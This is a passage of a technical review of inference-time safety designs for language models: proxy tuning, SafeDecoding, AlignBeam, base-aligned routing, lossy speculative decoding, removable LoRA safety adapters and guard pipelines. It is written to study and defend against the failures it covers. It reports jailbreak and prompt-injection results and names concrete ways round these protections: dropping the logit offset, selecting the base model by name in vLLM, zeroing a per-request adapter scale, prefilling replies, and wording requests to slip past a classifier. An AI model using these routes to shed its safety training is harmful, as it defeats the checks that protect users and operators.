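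Increasing the strength of the offset doesn't fix a weak small model. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, 2025) steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a 1.1-billion-parameter model they trained to stop partway through a harmful reply. When they used a simple weighted combination of the two models, a low strength left the large model unsafe and a high strength badly damaged its performance at mathematics. To get acceptable safety and mathematics together, they had to use a speculative method to switch between two combination rules during the reply.

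The large model's abilities carry over well to the combined system. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from another family, OLMo 2, to steer the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The combined system followed instructions as well as the small aligned model, with a 33.5% win rate for both, but scored 76.6% on school mathematics against the small model's 51.9%. These benchmarks don't measure refusal, but if caution follows the same pattern as instruction-following, a larger base model would make the system more capable without making it more careful.

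All of these experiments compare averages. A more direct test of the lesson would be to find the harmful requests that the small model answers on its own and check whether the steered system answers them too.

### SafeDecoding: hardening the first tokens

The same arithmetic can strengthen a model that already refuses. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, had a chat model write refusals to 36 harmful questions, kept the clear ones, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them, which took under a minute. This hardened copy is the expert. For each of the first two tokens of a reply, the system finds at least five tokens that rank highly with both models, and scores each one as

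p_original + α(p_expert − p_original), with α = 3

From the third token on, the original model generates the response alone. The expert would make a poor assistant by itself because it refuses too many harmless requests. It scored 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, compared with 6.70 for the original.

Xu and colleagues tested the design against six published jailbreak methods. On Vicuna, a weakly aligned chat model, attack success rates fell from 40–100% to 0–9%. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell slightly to 6.63, and replies took 7% longer. The design did much worse on Dolphin, a less restricted version of Llama 2. Attack success on direct harmful requests fell only from 90% to 66%, and one jailbreak method still succeeded every time. Steering two tokens seems to work best when the original model tends to continue the refusal.

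In 31 of 250 replies, the system refused and then complied. Attack success is measured by searching for refusal phrases, so such a reply can count as safe. On Guanaco, another chat model, one jailbreak method had a measured success rate of 2%, but GPT-4 rated the replies 2.54 for harm on a scale from 1 to 5.

Wang and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply, which some interfaces allow. When the attacker supplied 20 tokens, attack success on Llama 2 7B was 34.2% without SafeDecoding and 34.5% with it. On Vicuna it was 68.8% in both cases. They also found more needless refusals than the MT-Bench scores suggest. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's refusal rate from 20.0% to 28.4%.

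### AlignBeam: carrying refusals across model families

SafeDecoding and proxy tuning need models that share a vocabulary, because they add the models' scores token by token. AlignBeam, from Chawla and colleagues, removes this requirement. It takes the 50 most likely next tokens from a small aligned model, converts them to text, and looks up the matching tokens in the large model's vocabulary. It then mixes the two models' probabilities equally. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the small model's tokens have no single match, and the default version drops them.

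The mixing covers only the first six tokens of three candidate replies. The large model then finishes each candidate on its own, and a small judge model picks the safest. A specialist mathematics model needed 20 mixed tokens, because with only six it tended to refuse and then answer.

Across five models, including two base models, average refusals rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on standard HarmBench. With a 3-billion-parameter aligned model, the method also raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model's AdvBench refusals from 16.4% to 87.3%. On WildJailbreak, the five-model average rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues explain that these requests spread the harmful content over several sentences, so its effect extends past the steered opening.

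AlignBeam can also make a well-aligned model less safe. Applying it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered the share of WildJailbreak replies that the judge counted as correct from 62.2% to 52.0%.

The reported loss of usefulness is small but hard to interpret. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on a mathematics test and a medical test, but these tests didn't use the same configuration as the main safety tests. They used one candidate reply instead of three, no judge, and a more permissive prompt for the aligned model. In the safety configuration, Llama 3.1 8B refused 22.3% of one set of harmless requests, up from 11.0%, and replies took about five times as long. Every test used a single message of 200 tokens or fewer, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence or work over several messages.

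### What remains when the small model fails

Losing both small models exposes the bare base model, but other faults in proxy tuning leave part of the calculation in place. The table applies them to the worked example, assuming that the code treats a missing model's logits as zeros:

| Fault | Logits for complying and refusing | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 5 | 1.8% |
| Untuned twin missing | 4 and 5 | 27% |
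| Small aligned model missing | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| Both small models missing | 4 and 1 | 95% |
| Small models loaded in each other's place | 7 and −3 | Over 99.9% |

The exact percentages depend on the invented logits, but a server can pass a basic check that all three models are running even if it has the sign of the offset wrong.

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. Without its offset, the 70B Llama 2 won only 3.7% of comparisons on ordinary instructions, so users would soon complain. A specialist that loses AlignBeam answers ordinary questions just as well, and faster, so the loss would be harder to notice. If SafeDecoding fails, the system falls back to the original chat model with whatever refusals it has, which is much safer than a bare base model.

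Loading the wrong small model may be harder to spot. Chawla and colleagues replaced AlignBeam's aligned model with its unaligned version, and refusals by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94.4% to 69.4% on AdvBench and from 79.0% to 38.7% on contextual HarmBench. Choosing among three candidates preserved some protection. Needless refusals hardly changed, at 25.4% against 22.3%, so an operator who tracked only needless refusals would probably miss the swap. Routine updates to the small model carry a similar risk, because in proxy tuning it is the main source of refusals. In the *GradShield* experiments, 10 to 25 steps of harmful fine-tuning were enough to change a model's usual opening from "I" to "Sure".

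A vocabulary mismatch can also break the offset. If two models number their tokens differently, adding their logits by token number raises the scores of unrelated words. Hayase and colleagues avoid this by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text, which all the models share. A narrower mismatch arises when the large model's server returns only the most likely tokens, as some commercial interfaces do. No offset, however large, can raise a refusal token that isn't on that list.

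The code that adds the logits should stop the system when a small model is missing. This code needs the large base model's raw logits, and anyone else who can read them can leave out the offset and sample from the base model directly.

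## What gets through when two models take turns writing a reply?

When two models take turns writing a reply, each token comes from one model or the other, so safety depends on the rule that picks the writer. A router can make replies more varied by deliberately giving some tokens to a base model, whose writing is less repetitive. *Speculative decoding* saves time by having a small *draft model* write ahead and a larger *target model* check its tokens. None of the draft model's behaviour gets through if the check is exact, but a lot can if the operator loosens the check for more speed.

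### How base–aligned collaboration picks a writer

Wang and colleagues call their router-based design *base–aligned collaboration*, or BACo. Their main experiments pair the Llama 3 8B base model with its chat version. A reply takes shape as follows:

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. Each time a word ends, the router picks the model that will write the next word.
3. That model draws tokens from its own probabilities, and the other model's scores have no effect on them.
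4. If the chosen model tries to end the reply, the system allows it only if ending is also the aligned model's top choice.

Some routing rules use confidence and others use the kind of word, and the best rule combined the two. It picks the aligned model if that model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, it picks the base model whenever the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ. Low confidence suggests that several continuations are plausible, so variety should do little harm. Raising γ gives the base model more of the reply, up to all of it at γ = 1.

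In one published example, the prompt asked for "one reputed job". In ten tries, the aligned model named data scientist seven times and pilot three times. The base model mostly rambled or wrote quiz questions. BACo's answers included a doctor, a policeman, a nurse anaesthetist and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant.

The team measured this trade-off with 11 measures of diversity and two of quality, on short instructions, chat and story writing. *Coverage* is the area under the curve that a method traces as its setting changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. BACo averaged 0.403, against 0.261 for the best earlier method and 0.186 for the aligned model at different temperatures. But the aligned model supplied more of the best individual trade-offs than BACo (39.0% against 32.7%), largely because high temperatures produce unusual wording. On measures of meaning, BACo supplied more (40.5% against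 29.2%).

Four human judges also preferred BACo. They rated its quality at 4.04 out of 5 on one set of prompts, against 2.83 for the aligned model, and found its replies more diverse in 79% of comparisons. But the researchers had adjusted both systems to get similar automatic quality scores. In a published example, they ran the aligned model at a temperature of 1.45 to do this, and two of its three replies broke down into gibberish. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how BACo compares with an aligned model at normal settings.

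A second aligned model can't easily replace the base model. Pairing two aligned models under the same router gave a coverage of 0.014 on the short instructions, compared with 0.474 for BACo.

### Would the combined system still refuse?

Wang and colleagues don't report testing BACo on harmful requests. Their benchmarks cover open-ended writing, conversation, mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. They acknowledge that greater diversity "might amplify harmful generations if safeguards are not in place", recommend content filtering, and say that BACo is not designed for safety-critical uses.

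Routing probably weakens refusals more than blending does. A blend gives great weight to an aligned model that is nearly certain, but that certainty has no effect on a token that a router gives to the base model. With the two models from the worked example for blending, a router that let each model choose the deciding token half the time would comply 45% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the even blend.

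BACo's first-token rule helps, but a first token such as "I" can begin either "I can't" or "I can". In all three writing tasks tested, the base model's share of the writing is also highest at the start of a reply, where refusals are usually decided, and then falls. The ending rule has a gap too. The aligned model can block an ending but can't force one, so if the router picks the base model after a refusal, the base model could keep writing.

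Other features may have the opposite effect. After an opening such as "I'm sorry, but I", a base model may be confident that a refusal follows, and the router would then give the next word to the aligned model. Only a test on harmful requests at each value of γ can settle which effect is larger. Logs of which model wrote each token would help explain the result.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving users a slider for γ. This raises the same problem as a user-controlled λ in a blend, since one end of the slider gives users the base model.

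### Speculative decoding with an exact check

Speculative decoding saves time because a large model can check several tokens at once but can write only one at a time. Google uses the technique for the AI summaries in its search engine, and the main software packages for serving language models support it. The model that drafts the tokens is usually a smaller chat model, but it could also be a base model.

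Write q(x) for the draft's probability of token x and p(x) for the target's. In each round:

1. The draft proposes several tokens, often five.
2. The target computes its own probabilities at all of those positions in a single pass.
3. Working from left to right, the system accepts each token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).
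5. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one more token from the target.

The result has exactly the target's distribution. A token x can enter the reply as an accepted proposal, with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(q(x), p(x)), where q is the draft's distribution and p is the target's. It can also enter as a replacement after a rejection. The total chance of rejection is the sum of q − p over the tokens where q is larger. Because p and q each add up to 1, this equals the sum of p − q over the tokens where p is larger, which is also the total that the replacement rule divides by. The two cancel, so x enters as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the probabilities of the two routes gives p(x).

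Suppose a draft model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and the target model complies 1% of the time. The system accepts a compliant proposal with probability 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. It accepts every refusal and replaces every rejected proposal with a refusal, so the final reply complies 0.9 × 0.011, or about 1%, of the time. The unsafe draft model doesn't make the reply less safe, but it slows the system down because the system rejects most of its proposals.

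### What a looser check lets through

An operator can gain speed by relaxing the test, such as by multiplying q by 0.1 before the comparison. This makes the method *lossy*. In the example, the system then accepts a compliant proposal with probability 0.01/0.09, or 11.1%, and complies 10% of the time. The chance of at least one compliant opening in ten independent tries rises from about 10% with the strict test to about 65% with the relaxed one.

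Under the looser rule, the draft's alignment starts to matter. If the draft complied only 2% of the time, so would the system.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured this effect for six published lossy methods. They paired a Qwen3 draft model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 8 billion, and a Llama 3 draft model of 1 billion with one of 8 billion. All four were chat models, but the drafts were much easier to attack. On 200 jailbreak requests, the attack success rate was 80.5% for the small Qwen model and 10.5% for the large one. For Llama, it was 89.5% for the small model and 8.5% for the large one.

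The table shows how much of the target's advantage over the draft each method kept. A score of 0% matches the draft and 100% matches the target. Each figure is an average over settings from cautious to aggressive.

| Method | How it decides on a draft token | Jailbreak resistance kept (Qwen / Llama) | School mathematics kept (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Accepts with probability min(1, p/q) | 101.9% / 90.9% | 100.0% / 97.6% |
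| LossySD | Adds a fixed amount to the acceptance probability | 70.8% / 69.3% | 92.5% / 87.8% |
| BiLD | Relies on the draft while it is confident, and rolls back if the target finds a token too unlikely | 67.4% / 56.8% | 94.5% / 90.3% |
| SpecCascade | Uses a rule for when to trust the draft and when to defer to the target | 56.6% / 65.1% | 83.1% / 85.5% |
| FSD | Accepts if the two models' probabilities are similar enough | 92.7% / 61.0% | 94.0% / 94.5% |
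| FLy | Tolerates some mismatches, depending on the target's uncertainty | 82.6% / 75.2% | 95.1% / 91.5% |
| MARS | Also accepts the target's second choice if it scores close to the first | 99.3% / 81.7% | 99.8% / 99.6% |

Every lossy method preserved less of the target model's jailbreak resistance than of its mathematical ability. Averaged across the six methods and converted back into raw scores, Qwen's attack success rate rose from 10.5% for the target alone to about 26%, while its accuracy in mathematics fell from 93% to 90%. For Llama, attack success rose from 8.5% to about 34%, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. An operator who checked only the mathematics scores would miss the larger loss of jailbreak resistance.

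The Llama result probably overstates the effect of the lossy methods. Exact decoding should match the target, but its score corresponds to an attack success rate of about 16%, compared with the target's 8.5%. The difference is about 15 of the 200 requests, and rounding errors or inconsistent judging could explain it. The lossy methods still had roughly double the attack success rate of exact decoding.

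Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. For several methods, resistance to attacks began to fall when the system accepted about 30% of draft tokens, while mathematics and programming scores did not fall until about 70%. The attacker needs only access to the public interface and doesn't need to know that the system uses a draft.

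Lossy decoding also saved little time over exact decoding on ordinary work. On mathematics problems, the Qwen pair ran 1.82 times as fast as the target alone with lossy decoding and 1.81 times as fast with exact decoding. The Llama pair ran 1.85 and 1.76 times as fast. The gain was much larger on jailbreak requests, where the Qwen pair ran 1.54 times as fast with lossy decoding and 1.05 times as fast with exact decoding. The models disagree on these requests, so an exact check rejects many of the draft's tokens. These averages include cautious settings, and an aggressive setting may save more time.

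### Checking the first tokens more strictly

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between safety and usefulness with a bound. The change in a system's average score on a task is at most

Σ_t TV_t · I_t

TV_t, the total variation distance, measures how far the looser rule moves the probabilities at position t away from the target's. I_t is the most that the choice of token at that position can change the final score. In the measurements, both quantities were largest in the first few tokens of replies to attacks. In mathematics and programming, I_t is spread more evenly over the reply because a mistake at any step can spoil the answer.

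The SecureSD defence applies the exact rule to the first L tokens and the looser rule to the rest. It reduced attack success by up to 92.4%, and reportedly kept 99.8% of the decoding speedup and 98.4% of the usefulness of existing methods.

The default setting, L = 1, worked much better for Qwen than for Llama. The average attack success rate on the jailbreak requests fell from about 26% to 7% for Qwen, but only from 34% to 31% for Llama. With L = 4, Llama's rate fell to about 8%, with almost no loss of speed. The draft's influence lasted for more tokens in the Llama pair, so operators need to choose L by testing their own pair. Zhang and colleagues recommend a relatively large L when no suitable test data exists, because the extra checks take little time.

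Using a larger target model doesn't remove the problem. When the target was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, lossy decoding kept 57% of its jailbreak resistance, and SecureSD raised this only to 69%.

Protecting only the opening leaves the system open to attacks that take effect later. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 prompt injections of this kind with L = 12. For Qwen, SecureSD reduced attack success from 58.5% to 39.5%, close to the 37.5% for the target alone. They suggest that after a safe opening, the target's outputs differ from the draft's more often, so the system keeps rejecting unsafe proposals even under the looser rule.

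### A hostile draft at temperature zero

Exact decoding is safe in theory, but a programming error could still let the draft model's behaviour through. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for such leaks in vLLM, a widely used serving package. At temperature zero a model always chooses its most likely token, so vLLM should accept a draft token only if it is the target model's top choice.

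In the most demanding test, Kadadekar trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer harmful replies. By itself, the altered model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% before the training. Kadadekar then used it as the draft model for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama. All 4,006 replies were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the normal draft model.

The study had a core of 16,783 samples and an expansion of 48,072. In the core tests, about 9% of replies differed in some way from the target's own, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. An automatic classifier scored safety differently in only 10 of the 2,859 pairs of replies. In the expansion, the 44,066 samples with suitable comparisons showed no detectable change in safety. The other 4,006 came from a 70-billion-parameter target that Kadadekar didn't run without a draft model, so they can't show whether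 speculative decoding changed its behaviour.

These results show only that, in one version of vLLM, with small Llama and Qwen models at temperature zero, an unsafe draft model had no measurable effect on single-turn replies. The separate comparisons of refusal rates could have missed changes of less than about 7 percentage points, but the identical replies are stronger evidence. Kadadekar didn't test higher temperatures, other serving software, long conversations, or newer designs in which the draft model proposes a branching tree of tokens. The proof for the exact rule covers higher temperatures, so the remaining uncertainty there is whether the software follows the rule.

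Kadadekar's study doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose main experiments also ran at temperature zero. Kadadekar included a looser acceptance rule, but at that temperature it behaves almost like the exact one. The six lossy methods, by contrast, can accept a token that isn't the target model's top choice even at temperature zero.

An exact check also reproduces the target model's own failures. Kadadekar's 3-billion-parameter Llama refused 79% of direct harmful requests, both alone and with either draft model. *SafeSpec* (2026) therefore adds a safety check to the decoding loop and samples several continuations to find a safe one. It reports significantly lower attack success while keeping the speed gain on harmless requests.

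### When the small model is the safer one

The draft model can also be the safer of the two. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang and colleagues used their 1.1-billion-parameter model, which stops partway through a harmful reply, as the draft. The draft is supposed to change the output, so the system gives up the exact rule.

The system tracks the *match ratio*, the share of recent tokens that the small draft model proposed and the combined system accepted. On harmless requests the two models usually agree, and the system chooses from a list of tokens that both rank highly. If the large model's top tokens are missing from that list, the system uses the large model's own list instead. A low match ratio suggests that the large model is complying where the draft would refuse, so the system considers the top tokens of either model and gives the draft more weight. The draft's influence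 therefore grows when the two models disagree, whereas proxy tuning applies a fixed logit offset.

When an attacker wrote the first 20 tokens of the reply, the method cut attack success from 34.2% to 5.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and from 68.8% to 10.3% on Vicuna. Training the large models directly to recover from such openings gave success rates of 4.5% and 26.7%, so the small model did about as well on Llama 2 and considerably better on Vicuna. The method did slightly worse than SafeDecoding against three other jailbreak methods on Vicuna.

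The method added few needless refusals. Llama 2 refused 20.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 20.0% without the method. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest model tested, took 29% less time per token with the method than alone, but its score in school mathematics fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

The protection depends on loading the right draft model. An ordinary draft model would be more likely to continue a harmful reply that the large model had begun. If it did, the match ratio would stay high, and nothing would trigger the system's switch to its safer mode.

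## What if the safety training sits in a removable adapter?

If all of a model's safety training is in an adapter, anyone who can run the model without the adapter gets the base model. Most adapters use *low-rank adaptation*, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced as an efficient way to customise large models. Running without the adapter is harmless in many systems because the underlying model is already aligned, but it is dangerous when the underlying model is a raw base model.

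### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes

h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

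In GPT-3, a weight matrix W can have 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million weights. At rank 4, the adapter's matrices B and A have 12,288 × 4 weights each, or 98,304 in total, which is one for every 1,536 in W. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3's attention layers, the file for each customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The original weights stay loaded so that all versions can share one copy, which cuts the total for a hundred versions from 35,000 gigabytes to about 354.

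If the server sets the scale to zero or skips the second term, the layer computes h = Wx, exactly as in the original model. An operator can instead add BA to W in advance and serve the merged matrix. But Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W, so anyone who has the merged weights and the adapter file can undo the merge, apart from rounding errors. Multiplying the adapter's term by a number between 0 and 1 gives the weight interpolation described earlier, so refusals may weaken abruptly as that number falls.

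### What remains without the adapter

| Model underneath | What the adapter adds | What answers if the adapter is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | A skill, such as writing database queries | The aligned model |
| Aligned model | Extra refusals | The aligned model, with its original refusals |
| Raw base model | Instruction-following and all the safety training | The base model |
| Aligned model | Permission to answer on restricted topics | The aligned model, with its refusals intact |

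The first row is the most familiar case, where losing the adapter mostly means losing the skill. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained task adapters on four chat models. Harmful replies generally became more common early in training and then less common. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, a 1-billion-parameter Llama was less safe, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer. Some of these scores are unreliable, because models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, which the automatic judge often marked as unsafe.

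Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested the second row. They trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreak attempts paired with safe replies and describe the result as a "plug-and-play" safety patch. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised requests and conversation scores on MT-Bench:

| Chat model | Attack success without / with adapter | Conversation score without / with adapter |
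|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1% / 7.8% | 7.65 / 7.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% / 0.5% | 7.43 / 7.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7% / 7.2% | 6.55 / 6.20 |

The small change in conversation scores is good for users, but as with AlignBeam, it makes a lost safety component hard to notice. If the Qwen system lost its adapter, attacks would succeed about five times as often while ordinary conversations stayed about as good. Losing the adapter on a raw base model would be easier to spot but probably more dangerous.

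A very small adapter can hold refusal training. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, made three reasoning models about as safe as full retraining did, with much less harm to their reasoning. They didn't test jailbreaks. They also report that LoRA lost this advantage on an ordinary instruction-following model, whereas Mou and colleagues found a clear one on three such models. The two teams used different training data, which may explain the disagreement.

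Safety training can also sit in removable parts other than adapters. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores each safety rule in a few learned tokens that the system activates when it answers a request. The model itself doesn't change, so leaving out the tokens removes the rule.

*Palette* (2026), in the last row of the table, uses adapters to relax an aligned model's refusals on particular topics for authorised users. Losing such an adapter makes the system more cautious. The risk comes instead from unauthorised use of the adapters, so the operator has to control who can load them.

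### How vLLM serves adapters

The serving package vLLM treats an adapter as one more model that users can request. In the example on its documentation page *LoRA Adapters*, an operator starts a server with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and an adapter for writing database queries. The server then lists both the adapter and the original model as available, and the "model" field of each request selects between them. Anyone who can send requests can therefore get the original model by naming it, unless the operator puts a gateway with a list of permitted models in front of the server.

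Offering users the original model by name is harmless in the documentation's example because that model is aligned. An older version of vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* used the Llama 2 7B base model instead, so an operator who copied the example would have offered users a base model by name. An example in SGLang's *LoRA Serving*, the documentation for another serving package, reserves one slot for an adapter and one for the base model.

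According to its documentation, vLLM currently allows only one adapter per prompt. If a raw base model has one adapter for safety and another for medical questions, a request for the medical adapter runs without the safety adapter. To get both behaviors, the operator has to merge the adapters or train the medical adapter to also refuse harmful requests.

Users can't load or unload adapters while vLLM is running unless an operator enables adapter support and sets a separate environment variable. The current documentation says that operators should not load adapters at runtime in production except in "an isolated, fully trusted environment". The older version only called this risky, because users might take part in managing adapters.

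When runtime loading is on, vLLM provides functions that add and remove adapters. The same API key protects these functions and ordinary requests, so a user who has the key for chatting can also change the adapters. The documentation advises operators not to rely on the key alone, because many other sensitive functions on the server don't check it. *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a bug that let callers use vLLM without the key from version 0.3.0 until it was fixed in 0.22.0.

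The software company Red Hat reports in *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) that teams sometimes carry the runtime-loading setting into production when they copy a configuration from development. It recommends loading approved adapters at startup and identifying each by a cryptographic hash of its contents. The hash matters because vLLM can replace an adapter with new weights under the same name.

### Losing the adapter by accident

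Even without an attack, several ordinary settings can stop an adapter from being applied. vLLM lets operators assign a default adapter to each type of input, such as audio or images. If a prompt contains two types that each have a default adapter, vLLM applies neither. The feature is meant for models that need an adapter to process audio or images, but an operator who used it for safety would be running the model without its safety training on those mixed prompts.

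Another vLLM setting restricts adapters to certain parts of the model to improve speed. One documented option applies them only to the output projection layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman put their safety adapters in the feed-forward layers instead, so this option would disable them.

Modular's *LoRA adapters* documentation for the MAX server states that adapter support is off by default and that, while it is off, the server ignores any adapter arguments in a request. An application could apparently ask for the safety adapter and get an answer from the original model without an error. Rejecting the request would be safer.

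Public adapters can also be faulty. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports that some adapters in public collections were built for a different version of the base model, and others have weights that change almost nothing. A server could list such an adapter as loaded even though it adds no refusals, so a better startup check is to send the running system a few harmful requests and confirm that it refuses them.

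### Disentangled Safety Adapters

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple designed adapters that run beside the base model and read its internal activity without changing its calculations (*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, 2025). LoRA, by contrast, alters the internal activity of the layers it modifies and of those that follow. One kind of Apple adapter classifies content as safe or unsafe, and another changes the reply.

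The team built three versions of the classifier. The simplest is a logistic regression on the base model's activity. The second is a stack of small layers that read the activity at every layer of the base model, and the third is a 25-million-parameter side network that does the same. They compared these with separate guard models, using a score called AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one:

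| Classifier | Added computation | Hate speech | Unsafe requests | Unsafe replies | Factual errors in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard, 25M | Under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | Under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Small layers | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Side network, 25M | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 7B | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

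The side network did about as well as a guard the size of the base model, with less than a hundredth of the compute. Krishna and colleagues caution that they may not have found the best way to train the larger guard.

The system changes its replies by blending the adapter's logits with the base model's. It uses the same rule as decoding-time realignment, but the operator doesn't have to run two full models. λ is again the aligned share, although the paper uses it for the unaligned share. The base model was Zephyr-7B, which follows instructions but has had no explicit safety training.

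The team tried two main designs for this adapter. One is an improved side network that predicts corrections to the base model's logits. The other copies the base model's last two layers and trains only the copies. Either can run on every request or only on requests that the classifier flags as unsafe, which the paper calls *targeted alignment*. The team measured harmful help with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, and quality with MT-Bench:

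| System | Reduction in harmful help | Quality kept | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA safety training | 93% | 90% | None |
| Side network, λ = 0.6 | 45% | 91% | Under 1% |
| Copied layers, λ = 1 | 86% | 92% | About 6% |
| Side network, flagged requests only, λ = 1 | 93% | 98% | Under 2% |
| Copied layers, flagged requests only, λ = 1 | 83% | No clear loss | Under 8% |

Targeted alignment gave the best combination of safety and quality, but part of its safety score may come from incoherent replies. StrongREJECT gives a low harmfulness score to any unhelpful reply, including an incoherent one. When the side network ran on every request, quality fell quickly as λ rose above 0.6, so at λ = 1 some replies to flagged requests may have been useless text instead of refusals.

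A bigger concern is that the system sets λ to 0 for requests the classifier considers safe, so Zephyr answers them alone. An attacker with only ordinary chat access could reach a model without safety training by wording a harmful request so that the classifier misses it. The copied layers lost just three percentage points of safety when they ran only on flagged requests, which suggests that the classifier missed few of the test requests. But the paper doesn't report tests with requests written to fool the classifier. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a poor classifier could reduce overall safety. A more cautious design would keep a moderate λ for requests that seem safe and raise it for those that don't, with some loss of quality.

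The main advantage of a separate adapter is that the developer can respond quickly to a new kind of attack by retraining and replacing the small adapter, without retraining the main model. But a mistaken or malicious update is just as easy to deploy, and it could weaken refusals for every user at once.

As with other blends, a user who can set λ to 0 gets the base model. A similar setting already exists for LoRA in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. A change to its server, *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request*, lets each request include a field that sets an adapter's scale and overrides the server-wide value. A scale of 0 disables the adapter. Even if an operator sets the safety adapter to full strength server-wide, users who can send that field can turn it off. The server should remove the field from outside requests.

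### Combining adapters

Merging adapters adds their changes to the same weights, giving W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ for two adapters. Because the layers are non-linear, the merged model may not behave like a combination of the separate ones. Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters that had passed their checks into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school mathematics and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a programming test. It hardly changed on a harder mathematics test. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that merging can also make a model's reasoning text leak into its answers.

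Neither result measures refusals, but *Colluding LoRA* (2026) found that adapters that are harmless alone can severely weaken a model's refusals when combined. Approving adapters one at a time is therefore not enough. Testing pairs isn't enough either, because three adapters can conflict even when every pair looks safe (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, 2026). A collection of 20 adapters has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all. An operator can't test them all, but can test the few that customers need and have the server reject the rest. The tests should use the same scales and merging method as the live system.

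Careful training may make some adapters safer to combine. *Palette* trains each adapter to change almost nothing outside its own topic, so that the operator can combine several. This works only if one developer trains all the adapters the same way, and it offers no assurance about an adapter from someone else.

### Adapters on the user's own device

Access controls on a server don't help when the base model and the adapter are both on the user's device. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp describes options for loading one or more adapter files and setting their scale. Whoever starts the program chooses these options and can leave the adapter out. Krishna and colleagues suggest their design for such client-side use because it needs little extra computation.

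A manufacturer can make removal harder by encrypting the files and allowing only approved software to run them. But someone who gains full control of the device may still be able to extract the weights and run them elsewhere without the adapter or any monitoring. Shipping only merged weights would avoid handing over a separate base model, but the user could still fine-tune the merged one.

The added risk depends on whether the base model is already public. If anyone can download it, removing the adapter on a laptop gives the user nothing new. If the manufacturer has kept it private, putting it on millions of devices comes close to publishing it, and the manufacturer can't recall copies that people extract.

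## What if a separate guard does the refusing?

A separate guard can make a system very safe while the guard works. When it misses a request or stops running, safety depends on the model behind it. An aligned model still refuses most harmful requests, but an unaligned base model answers most of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, falls between these cases. Its guard covers a few dangerous fields, and the less restricted model behind it still refuses most other harmful requests.

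### From request to reply

A full guard pipeline handles a message in four steps:

1. **Input check.** A classifier reads the request, usually with the earlier conversation, and scores how likely it is to be harmful.
2. **Generation.** If the score is below a threshold, the model starts writing.
3. **Output check.** A classifier reads the reply, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing. Checking during generation avoids a delay, but the user may see the beginning of a harmful reply before the system cuts it off.
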